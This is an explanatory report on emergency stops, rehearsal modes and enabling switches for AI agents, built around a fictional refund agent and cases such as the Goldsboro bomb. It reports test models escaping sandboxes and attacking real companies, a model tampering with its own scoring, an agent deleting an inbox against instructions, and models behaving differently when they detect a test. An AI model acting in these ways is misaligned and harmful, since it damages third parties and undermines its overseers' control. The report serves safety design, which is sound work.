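# Default-off configuration and emergency stops for autonomous AI systems

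## What a default-off agent with an emergency stop is

A default-off agent is an AI system that cannot change anything in the outside world until people deliberately allow it to. It starts in rehearsal mode, where it records or simulates its steps without carrying them out. Its steps take effect only in live mode, which it enters after someone has turned on several separate controls called enabling switches. The emergency stop, a simple control outside the agent, halts it at once. Law and the press usually call this control a kill switch. Stopping machinery is an old problem. The United States Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes in 1893, and escalators and chemical plants have their own stopping arrangements. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats these as background to the same problem in AI.

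An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps using tools such as email, payments, code or motors. These tools make stopping urgent because they let the agent act on its mistakes. For example, an agent that gets a refund policy wrong and has access to the payment system sends the money, whereas a chatbot would only misinform the customer.

A real action is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as making a payment, deleting a file or moving a robot arm. Its commit point is the moment after which the agent's tool can no longer take it back by itself. For example, the tool can cancel an email during the thirty seconds it waits in an outbox, but not once it has left the server. A safe state is a condition people can leave the system in without it causing further harm. A stopped escalator is in a safe state, but an aircraft in flight with its engines off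 is not. A design is fail-safe if a fault, such as a loss of signal or power, puts the system in its safe state. A stop is latching if the system stays stopped until a person deliberately resets it.

### Five states and the moves between them

The pattern is easiest to follow as a set of states with a few permitted moves between them. The middle column takes an agent that handles a shop's refunds as an example and shows what happens to a single refund in each state.

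| State | What happens to a refund | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing; the customer's message waits in the inbox | To rehearsal |
| Rehearsal | The program writes the refund in a log and sends no money | To enabled, once every enabling switch is on; to off; to stopped |
| Enabled | Still only a log entry, though the payment tool is ready | To live, on a separate start command; to rehearsal, if any switch goes off; to off; to stopped |
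| Live | The money goes out | To rehearsal or off, by ordinary shutdown; to stopped |
| Stopped | No money goes out and no new task begins | To rehearsal only, after a person resets the stop |

Enabled is a separate state so that turning on the last switch does not itself start the agent, just as starting a car's engine in neutral does not move the car. A stopped system goes back to rehearsal, never straight to live, because the stop ends the harm but does not fix the fault. If the fault is still there, it will show up in the rehearsal log without causing harm.

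The table doesn't cover missing or unreadable settings, and in those cases the agent is in rehearsal. A programmer can easily get this backwards by writing the refund tool so that it pays unless a setting called "rehearsal" is set to "yes". If someone then misspells the setting, or a new server starts without its configuration file, the tool pays. A default-off version pays only if it reads exactly "live" from every switch, so a blank, a typing error or a damaged file produces a log entry instead of a payment.

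Machinery law already contains the same idea, that a machine should need a positive signal to keep running. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, if a component of an interlocking guard (a movable cover that must be shut before a machine will run) is missing or fails, the machine must not start or its hazardous motion must stop. Autonomous mobile machinery that has a supervisory function (a remote link for a person who watches over it) must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. Remote-controlled machinery must stop by itself if a validation signal, which engineers call a heartbeat, does not arrive within a specified time.

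### The refund agent

The running example is a fictional online shop. Its agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and instructs a payment provider to send refunds. Each minute it issues 20 refunds of $50, for a total of $1,000. The refund tool can withdraw an instruction until the provider accepts it, which is the commit point. After that, the shop has to ask the customer to return the money.

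On Monday the staff start the program, which moves the agent from off to rehearsal. It works through real messages and logs the refunds it would have made, which the staff compare with their own decisions. On Thursday the manager changes the setting to live and the finance department issues a payment key. Both switches are now on, so the agent is enabled, but no money moves yet. The manager then gives the start command.

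On Saturday a courier's delay fills the inbox with questions about late parcels, and the agent begins to treat every question as a claim. A clerk notices after six minutes and presses the stop two minutes later. By then 160 wrong refunds, worth $8,000, have passed the commit point. The stop can't reverse them, but it prevents any more. When the server restarts overnight, the agent stays stopped because the stop latches. On Sunday the staff reset the agent to rehearsal and see the same fault produce log entries instead of payments. They correct the fault and go through both switches again.

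The fault is plausible. Digital Today reports that Suja Viswesan, a vice-president at IBM, described a customer-service agent that approved refunds on its own, against company policy. The report doesn't identify the company or give the sum.

### Why have an emergency stop at all

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* argues that a stop lets people pause a system, assess the damage and then work out what went wrong. They can use it before they know the cause of a fault, which can take days to find. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents only later. Hugging Face used its own defences rather than an off switch on the agents,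 so the case supports only the narrow point that a defender needs to see that something is wrong, but not what or why.

A stop also limits the loss. When an agent repeats the same kind of harm, the total loss is the rate of harmful actions, times the loss from each, times the time to stop. That time runs from the first harmful action to the last, and includes noticing the problem, deciding to stop the agent, pressing the stop and waiting for it to take effect. The refund agent loses $1,000 for every minute it keeps running. If nobody had looked until Sunday morning, sixteen hours later, the same fault would have cost $960,000.

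Stopping also costs little compared with the harm it can prevent. Suppose an hour's pause costs the shop $200, because clerks have to issue the urgent refunds by hand, and an hour of wrong refunds costs $60,000. Pressing the stop is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is greater than one in 300, so a clerk should press it even on a vague feeling that the numbers look odd. The $200 is invented, but the same comparison applies with other figures, which is why an emergency stop should not wait for proof.

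The argument holds only if the stop reaches everything, someone or something triggers it in time, and stopping is safer than continuing.

Reach is the condition that sceptics of AI kill switches question most. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, no single button or plug can shut off AI because the strongest systems run across many computers, and companies are instead experimenting with layers that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. His objection is sound, but it applies to a switch for all AI everywhere, and he recommends that firms control the agents they run themselves. A shop can do that, but it has to know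 what it is running, because a second copy of the refund agent, or a batch of refunds already scheduled with the payment provider, will carry on after the first copy has halted.

An emergency stop can fail on timing because nobody acts or because the harm is over before anyone can. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm that Perez analysed, there was no stop of any kind. The calculation above assumes a series of small losses that a stop can interrupt, but an agent can delete a customer database in one command. Protection against that has to come earlier, from rehearsal and the enabling switches.

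Whether stopping is safer than continuing depends on what else relies on the system. Stopping the refund agent does little harm, since customers can wait an hour. Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release that its operators fear, because the running process keeps heat and pressure in check. As companies build AI into services that people depend on, more agents will be risky to stop, and the $200 in the sum will grow.

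### What an emergency stop is not

In an ordinary shutdown, the agent's own program finishes or hands over open tasks, saves its records and closes. This is the right way to stop an agent that is working normally, but it is useless if the program itself has gone wrong. A person or a monitoring device triggers an emergency stop with a single action, which overrides whatever the agent is doing, even if that leaves tasks half-done. (Machine standards also distinguish between cutting the power at once and a controlled wind-down.) Published figures on how often companies "shut down" agents rarely separate ordinary shutdowns from emergency stops. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, paid for by the vendor Sinch, in which 74% had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. The figure suggests that withdrawing an agent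 is common, but it doesn't show how many of those companies could have done it within a minute.

Where a stop is located matters as much as how fast it works. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, describe industrial kill switches, such as emergency buttons and dead-man's controls, as a property of the environment in which a process runs, not of the process itself. For AI, they call a switch internal if it changes the agent, for example through its training or standing instructions, and external if it acts only through the agent's environment.

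Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told OpenClaw, an agent program, to confirm before acting, but in February 2026 it began deleting her inbox. *AI agents behaving badly*, a collection of cases from the accountants' institute ICAEW, reports that she stopped it by switching off her computer. Her instruction was a stop inside the agent, and when it failed she used one outside the agent, the power switch.

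Perez explains why this should hold in general. The AI model in an agent produces only text, including requests to use a tool. A request becomes a payment when the ordinary program that holds the account executes it. People can stop that program by revoking its password or key, closing the account, or cutting the connection. They can do this whatever the model writes, provided the agent cannot alter these controls.

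In this report, an emergency stop is a control outside the agent that works without the agent's compliance, such as cancelling its payment key. The external switches that Lee and colleagues test don't meet this definition, because they are passages of text placed in web pages and work only if the agent reads them and complies.

### The escalator button

The red stop button beside an escalator meets all three conditions about as well as any stop can. It halts the whole machine, anyone may press it, the danger is easy to see, and a stopped escalator is usually safer than a moving one. The button still fails in two opposite ways.

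An emergency stop can fail because nobody presses it, even when the button is there and anyone is allowed to use it. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. In Perez's account, surveillance video shows riders passing for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, but none pressed the marked button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past before someone called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. According to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, the transit authority afterwards reminded the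 public that anyone can stop an escalator with the red button at its top or bottom.

In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second rider. By then the authority had run a campaign about the stop buttons, and Perez notes that this time the escalator was stopped within about two minutes. According to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), the rider just ahead pressed the button, and the trapped rider's hand was injured. The campaign may have helped, as may the luck of having someone a few steps away, but two accidents are too few to tell.

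The opposite failure is pressing the button without cause. Escalators have a "glide stop" for routine halts, which slows the steps gradually so that riders keep their balance, but the emergency stop takes effect immediately and can throw people down. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its buttons for years because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. The designer has to decide whether it is worse to delay rescue by hiding the button or to invite misuse by making it conspicuous.

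A prankster can stop an agent too. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. This is a reason to give the refund agent a stop button that every clerk can press but no customer can. If a clerk presses it by mistake, refunds are slow for an hour, but no one is hurt.

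## Running the agent in rehearsal mode

A rehearsal lets staff find an agent's mistakes before they cause harm. What staff can learn depends largely on the point at which they block the agent's requests from taking effect.

### Where to make the cut

The agent's own instructions are the weakest place to enforce rehearsal mode. A shop can tell its agent to describe refunds instead of sending them, but then the rehearsal is safe only if the agent follows instructions, which is one of the things the shop is testing.

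The refund tool is a better place to stop the action. In rehearsal mode, it logs the request and stops there, so the agent works as it would live, but the code that contacts the payment provider never runs. To test that code too, the shop can let the request through to a test account, which many providers offer and which accepts instructions without moving money. Stopping the action later in the process tests more of the real system, but leaves fewer safeguards to prevent a mistake from moving the shop's real money.

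Rehearsal mode has to block the real effects of every tool the agent has. If the refund tool only writes to the log but the email tool still works, customers will get emails about refunds that were never issued. Keeping the payment key off the rehearsal server is also safer than relying on the code not to use it.

### Kinds of rehearsal

The simplest rehearsal mode logs the calls the agent intends to make without executing them. For example, given a customer's message and the order record, the agent logs "refund $50 on order 4417". Staff can then see whether the agent chose the right order and amount, but not whether the provider would have accepted the refund or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

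Terraform, a program that engineers use to set up cloud servers, splits the job into a "plan" step and an "apply" step. The engineer describes the servers they want, and Terraform compares that description with the existing servers and lists what it would create, change and destroy. Once the engineer has approved the list, a second command carries it out. A line that deletes a database is hard to miss. But the list can't include values that don't exist yet, such as the address of a new server, and the cloud company may still refuse a step after earlier ones have taken effect.

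An agent can submit a list of calls for approval in the same way, provided an ordinary program then executes the saved list. If the shop instead approves the list and asks the agent to do the work again, the refunds may differ from the ones it approved. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which five other national cyber agencies co-wrote, warns that agents may act differently even when the prompts look identical.

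Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of computers, has a dry-run mode that sends the request to the real server. The server checks the sender's permission, fills in default settings, applies the organisation's rules and returns the record it would have saved, but doesn't save it. This catches missing permissions and rule violations that wouldn't show up in a local log. However, Kubernetes starts programs only from saved records, so the engineer doesn't learn whether the program would have run or whether any computer had enough memory for it. A payment provider could offer something similar by checking whether a refund would go through without issuing it.

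In a simulated environment, another program generates the tools' replies, so the agent can work through a long task and encounter the apparent consequences of its earlier steps. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports an experiment in which a language model simulated every reply. Anthropic had deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In the simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own scoring. None of the several public Anthropic models put through the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to the same degree. Simulation let the company observe this behavior without harming real systems, but it can't show how an agent would handle conditions the simulation's designers left out.

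An agent runs in shadow when it receives the same live messages as a clerk but only the clerk's decisions take effect. Each message produces two decisions, so disagreements are easy to count. Live messages also include the misspelt order numbers and angry customers that test cases tend to lack. However, a shadow run can't show what would have happened next if the agent's decision had taken effect instead of the clerk's. If the agent would have asked for a photo and the clerk simply paid, the customer never sends a photo, and nobody learns how the agent would have handled it. When the two disagree, the clerk may be the one who is wrong. The clerk should decide before seeing the agent's answer, because seeing it first would make the two agree more often than they should.

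Paper trading gives a trading program live prices and imaginary money. The program places orders, a simulator fills them at the market price, and the resulting profits and losses determine how much the program can spend next. But paper orders don't affect the market. A large real order might push the price up as it fills, or never fill at all, so a strategy that is profitable on paper can lose money in live trading. The refund agent has a milder version of this problem, because more customers will ask for refunds once they learn that the shop grants them readily.

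An agent can move from rehearsal to live work gradually. The six agencies recommend widening an agent's access in phases and building in ways to reverse its actions. The shop might let refunds for one product go live while the rest stay in the log, or hold each instruction for a few minutes before passing it to the provider.

### A page from the refund agent's rehearsal

The fictional shop combines a log of intended calls with shadow running. Here are four entries from Tuesday morning:

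| Customer's message | Call in the log | Facts it rested on | Clerk's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The mug set arrived broken, photo attached" | Refund $50, order 4417 | Delivered Monday; not yet refunded | Refund $50 |
| "Where is my parcel?" | Send tracking link; no refund | In transit, due Wednesday | Send tracking link |
| "I posted the lamp back last week" | Refund $50, order 4392 | Return label issued; warehouse has not scanned the parcel | Wait for the parcel |
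| "You charged me twice" | Refund $50, order 4405 | Two payments of $50 on the same day | Refund $50 |

The agent made the wrong decision about the lamp. Without the column of facts, a clerk reading the log later would see only a plausible $50 refund. The staff add a rule that the warehouse must have scanned a returned item, and they restart the count because the earlier entries came from the agent before this change. By Wednesday evening they have checked 300 decisions in a row without finding a fault.

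### What 300 clean runs prove

Statisticians can judge such a record by the rule of three. If *n* independent runs contain no fault, the fault rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the shop, the upper limit is about 3/300, or 1%.

If the agent goes wrong with probability *p* on each run, the probability of *n* runs without a fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this would happen only one time in 20, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which gives the rule *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

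At 20 refunds a minute, the agent issues 28,800 a day. If 1% are faulty, that is 288 faulty refunds a day, worth $14,400. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 clean runs aren't enough to show it. To show that the agent averages less than one fault a day, the staff would need 86,400 clean decisions, or three full days of refunds. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take 720 hours.

Even this is generous, because the rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble live work. If all 300 messages were about the same delayed van, they would count as closer to one independent run than to 300.

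Faults much rarer than 1% can still be serious. During exercises run by Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for the companies that make them, models accidentally attacked real systems. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, then 300 rehearsals would have about a 3% chance of including at least one case, and a 95% chance would require 30,000 rehearsals. The incidents also tended to occur late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, so even a very large number of short rehearsals could have missed them.

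### How a rehearsal can mislead

An agent can change things just by looking them up, though staff usually let it do so freely in rehearsal because they assume it can't. When the agent opens a customer's message, the mail program may mark it as read, and the clerk who should have answered it then overlooks it. Opening a link in a message can confirm a subscription or use up a one-time code. Kubernetes has a similar problem, because organisations can attach their own checking programs to the server, and some of these change things elsewhere. The server rejects a dry run if it would have to call a checking program that might have such side effects.

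Replies can also cause trouble, since the refund tool has to send the agent something after logging a call. If it reports that the refund succeeded, the agent may look up the order, find no refund and issue another, and the log then contains a double refund that would never have happened live. Replying that the call was only logged reveals the rehearsal to the agent. One fix is to enter the pretended refunds in a scratch copy of the order records and direct the agent's later look-ups to it, though this takes work for every tool. Having a language model invent the replies is quicker, but new replies may contradict earlier ones.

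A plan can also go stale between approval and execution. Suppose a clerk approves 40 logged refunds on Tuesday for payment on Thursday. On Wednesday one of the customers phones and another clerk refunds her by hand, so on Thursday she gets a second $50. Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan if its own record of the servers has since changed, but changes made outside Terraform don't alter that record. It is safer to store the facts behind each refund, such as "not yet refunded", and check them again immediately before paying. Permissions go stale too. The six agencies warn about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an approval that should have lapsed.

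In rehearsal early in the week, the shop's agent correctly handled the few messages that asked about late parcels, but it went wrong on Saturday when the inbox filled with them. More rehearsals on ordinary days wouldn't have revealed the fault. The staff needed to simulate a surge, for example by replaying the messages from last December's courier strike at full speed.

Finally, an agent may behave differently because it recognises a test. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that the Muse Spark model showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had observed. The usual worry is that such an agent behaves well in rehearsal and badly afterwards, but it may also behave worse in rehearsal because it concludes that nothing is at stake.

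Test results are hard to interpret when a model can tell that it is in a simulation. In an assessment dated September 9, 2026, Anthropic recreated one of its own security incidents as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the original incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show how often they would do it in a real environment. The comparison between the models is probably more reliable than either figure, since they all faced the same task.

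The practical choice for the refund agent is to use the same instructions in rehearsal and live modes, and to block real refunds during rehearsal at a point the agent can't see.

### Rehearsals connected to the real world

The reverse failure is a rehearsal whose actions turn out to be real. According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’ that led to Meta*, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed such cases in 2026 from exercises that Irregular had set up, and OpenAI also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for letting its agents online. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The attack is harmless only while the model can't reach anyone real.

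The first detailed account was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither had noticed. Models entered the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database and extracted several hundred rows of live data. In another, 15 outside computers ran harmful software that a model had put online. Anthropic had also left off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so few other protections remained once the isolation had failed.

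Anthropic began its review on July 23, only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The test environment in that attack had been sealed, unlike Irregular's. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six that had reached real organisations, the earliest in April. In August it found a seventh, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

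The office of US Representative Casar criticised the company in a letter because the April incident had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, that she was taken aback that the three companies hadn't monitored their models in real time. One reason this is hard, according to Irregular, is that the logs are full of attacks that belong to the exercise, and existing monitoring tools flag most of those too.

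Meta confirmed its case in the first week of August. It said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Citing unnamed sources, Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed another company's internal systems. Meta wouldn't tell NPR (2026) more about what the model had done, but it promised Osmonbekov a full retrospective.

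Google followed on September 18. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May. Gemini should not have been online, and the exercise gave its fictional company the name of a real one. In all three cases the model stopped once it recognised the target was real. According to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Google said it hadn't made the incidents public because its safety measures had worked.

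That is a weak argument, because the model was already inside by the time it stopped. Three stops out of three are also compatible with a high failure rate. The shortcut 3/*n* does not work with so few runs, but solving (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 63%. A more direct reason for doubt comes from one of Anthropic's own models, which also broke off its attack after realising that the target was real. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same transcript, it carried on attacking in most of the reruns.

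It is still not entirely clear why the connection was open. Irregular says that internet access was available unintentionally, and that its engineers had picked a fictional company name that matched a little-known real domain. But it also says that some exercises need the internet to be realistic, since real attackers use it. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, so they expected the exercises to run differently. The Record points out that Irregular has given no total count. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic's three July incidents came from three different ones. The name clash therefore can't explain every case, though all the cases the companies have explained involved an open connection.

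Anthropic has also revised its explanation of why its models went as far as they did. In July it thought they had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, as the prompt encouraged them to. In September it withdrew that claim as too strong. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that a company was real but assumed it was a permitted target because it was reachable. Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated, but it behaved much the same when researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes both models as reckless. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

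In its August post, Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. It also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if the environment fails to block internet access, which would make the claim false.

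Anthropic has also added a monitor that blocks a suspected escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In its tests, the live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated the model's written claim that the environment was simulated as true. Irregular disabled the affected exercise, expanded its manual review and said that fictional names need to be checked before each run, since new domains appear all the time. Google said only that its testing partner had changed its processes.

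The shop has an easier job than Irregular because a rehearsal should make no real payments. Before each rehearsal, staff can try to send a one-cent refund from the rehearsal server to their own account. If the cent arrives, the server is connected to the real payment system and the rehearsal must not start. Staff can also set an alert for any payment from that server during the rehearsal, in case a connection opens after the test.

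## Enabling switches for real actions

In the Irregular exercises, an open internet connection was enough to turn a rehearsal into a real attack. Enabling switches make such accidents less likely because the agent can take real actions only when every switch is on, and a switch counts as off if there is any doubt about its state.

### Three switches for the refund agent

After losing $8,000 on Saturday, the shop adds a third switch to the two it already has. The manager still controls the "mode" setting and the finance department still issues the payment key. Now a supervisor also has to sign an approval, which lasts for one eight-hour shift. The refund tool, an ordinary program that the agent can't edit, checks all three before each payment:

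```
function may_pay():
    allowed = no
    try, for at most 2 seconds:
        mode     = read_setting("mode")     # the manager's switch
        key      = fetch_payment_key()      # the finance department's switch
        approval = read_approval()          # the supervisor's switch
        if mode is exactly "live"
           and key is valid now
           and approval names a supervisor on duty
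           and approval covers this server and this software version
           and approval has not expired:
               allowed = yes
    on any error or time-out:
        allowed = no
    return allowed

for each refund:
    if started and may_pay():
        pay(refund)
    else:
        started = no
        write_to_log(refund)
```

The function returns "no" by default, and only one path through it returns "yes". A blank setting, an expired key or a settings server that doesn't answer all lead to a log entry. The tool repeats the check for every refund, so it can't rely on a permission that has lapsed since start-up. Once a check has failed, the agent stays in rehearsal until someone gives the start command again, so a switch that goes off and back on can't restart the payments by itself.

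The three switches are in separate systems with separate owners. If they were all in one file, a single careless edit or an agent with access to that file could turn them all on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. They also recommend that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. The code above can't do this because it only checks the switches, not whether a refund is correct.

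The code is vulnerable because the same few lines read all three switches. If a programmer changes the first "no" to "yes" and breaks the test below it, the setting and the approval no longer matter. The key still matters, because the payment provider refuses any instruction without a valid key, whatever the shop's code does. At least one switch should be enforced this way, outside the system's own code.

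### Switches in working designs

Freqtrade, a free cryptocurrency trading program, has a dry-run setting that simulates trades. When a user creates a configuration, the program asks whether to enable dry-run, and the example in the documentation answers "Yes". Freqtrade's introduction advises users always to start in dry-run and not to risk money until they understand how the bot works and what profit or loss to expect. This is good advice, but the same user may choose the strategy, judge the simulated results and decide whether to enable dry-run, so overconfidence in the strategy can undermine all of these precautions.

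Industrial robots have a physical enabling switch. A technician who teaches a robot new movements often has to stand within reach of its arm, holding a control with a spring-loaded, three-position switch. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. After a hard squeeze, the technician has to release the switch completely before the middle position works again.

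Holding this switch only permits movement, and a separate command starts it, as with the refund agent. The technician has to keep holding the switch to maintain permission, whereas the shop's supervisor gives permission once per shift. But a technician who finds the grip tiring can tape the switch in the middle position, and then it no longer shows that anyone is there.

A two-person rule requires two people to act before something dangerous can happen. Designers often place the two controls too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule protects against one person's mistake or malice, but not against a false belief that both people share. It also adds very little protection when a supervisor signs because the manager has already signed.

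The six agencies similarly suggest that several agents should approve an action with moderate stakes, and that a person should also approve one with high stakes. However, agreement between agents that run on the same model is weak evidence, because they may misread the same message in the same way.

A switch can also depend on conditions. The *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, includes a guard that allows the AI component to run only within predefined limits, such as its field of use. The shop could allow live mode only while the inbox receives at most twice as many messages per hour as it did in rehearsal. This limit might have put the agent back in rehearsal on Saturday, before anyone noticed the wrong refunds.

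### How much another switch adds

If each switch has a probability *p* of being on when it should be off, and the faults are independent, then all *n* switches are wrongly on with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.01, the probability for three switches is one in a million.

Real switches share some of their faults. A simple way to include common-cause failures is to assume that a share *b* of each switch's faults affects all the switches at once. The probability of such a shared fault is *bp*. The remaining faults strike each switch separately with probability (1 − *b*)*p*, and all *n* switches have one at the same time with probability ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ. The total is therefore about

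*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ.

With *b* = 0.1 and three switches, this is 0.001 + 0.009³, or 0.0010007. The chance of failure has risen from one in a million to about one in a thousand, even though nine-tenths of the faults are still independent. The table shows what happens with other numbers of switches, again with *p* = 0.01:

| Switches | No shared faults | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
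| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If 10% of faults are shared, adding a fourth switch barely improves safety. Cutting the shared faults to 1% makes three switches about ten times safer. The 10% is only an illustration. Nobody can determine *b*, the fraction of faults that are shared, from a design, so the shop has to look for whatever its switches have in common, such as an administrator who can log in to all three systems.

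Extra switches also block legitimate work. If each one is wrongly off 1% of the time, three will block about 3% of valid refunds, and under the code above someone has to restart the agent each time. Annoyed staff will look for ways around the switches. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, credits the journalist Eric Schlosser with describing the same tension in nuclear weapons, which a state wants to go off every time it gives the order and never at any other time.

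### Goldsboro, 1961

According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), in 1958 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion negligible, citing safety controls that included four separate mechanisms needed to detonate a weapon. Their argument resembles the "no shared faults" column of the table. A few months later, a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that with proper controls the probability "approaches zero".

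In January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb had an explosive power of almost four million tons of TNT. Wellerstein quotes a review that traces how one of the bombs came to send its own firing signal. The review came from Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the safety engineering of US nuclear weapons.

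Each bomb had a safety pin that came out only when pulled sideways, which the crew could do from the cockpit with a cord. As the aircraft broke up, its bomb bay twisted far enough to pull the pin from one bomb and arm its generator. When the bomb fell out, a cable came loose and the generator began to supply power. Air-pressure switches then operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. On landing, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. Only the ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still in its safe position, and it prevented a nuclear explosion.

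The second bomb fell without its parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. Its conventional explosive went off on impact, without a nuclear explosion. Investigators found its ready-safe switch pointing to "armed", but the National Security Archive explains that the impact had turned the indicator and damaged the electrical contacts needed for a nuclear detonation, so this bomb had not been close to one.

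People still dispute how close the first bomb came to a nuclear explosion. Parker Jones, a Sandia scientist, concluded eight years later that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a catastrophe. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* also quotes him as saying that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety" for its airborne role. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1963 that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion.

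Others have taken the outcome as reassuring. In a film that Sandia made for its own staff, its engineers acknowledge that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, while others could say that all but one switch had operated. Both descriptions are accurate, but the important question is how reliable the last switch was. According to the film, ready-safe switches had operated inadvertently in about thirty other incidents, which is a reason to doubt it. The film doesn't give the number of switches in service, so a failure rate can't be calculated, but these incidents make the success at Goldsboro look partly lucky.

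Some sceptics argue that an accident is unlikely to set off this kind of bomb because all its explosive charges have to fire at precisely the same moment. Wellerstein answers that this applies to a fire or crash that ignites the explosive, but at Goldsboro the bomb was going through its normal firing sequence, which would have set off the charges together.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that accounts also differ on the number of safety switches, with some giving four and others six. The count matters less than what the switches responded to. Once the pin was out, most of the later steps followed simply because the bomb had fallen from the aircraft, which wouldn't happen in storage but could happen in a crash as well as an attack. The ready-safe switch held because it needed a signal from the cockpit that the crash didn't produce, though the second bomb's switch showed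 that this safeguard was not fully independent of the crash.

In the late 1960s a review set a limit of one in a million per year on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons, in accidents as well as in normal conditions. By the mid-1970s, however, Sandia's experts had found that they couldn't predict the probability of a detonation in some accident conditions, so they had no way to show that the weapons met the limit.

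The shop could make a similar mistake by copying the live server's disk to a test machine. The copy would contain the "live" setting and perhaps the payment key, so one routine act could turn on two switches. The test machine would still lack the supervisor's approval, which is stored elsewhere and names the server it covers.

### Knight Capital, 2012

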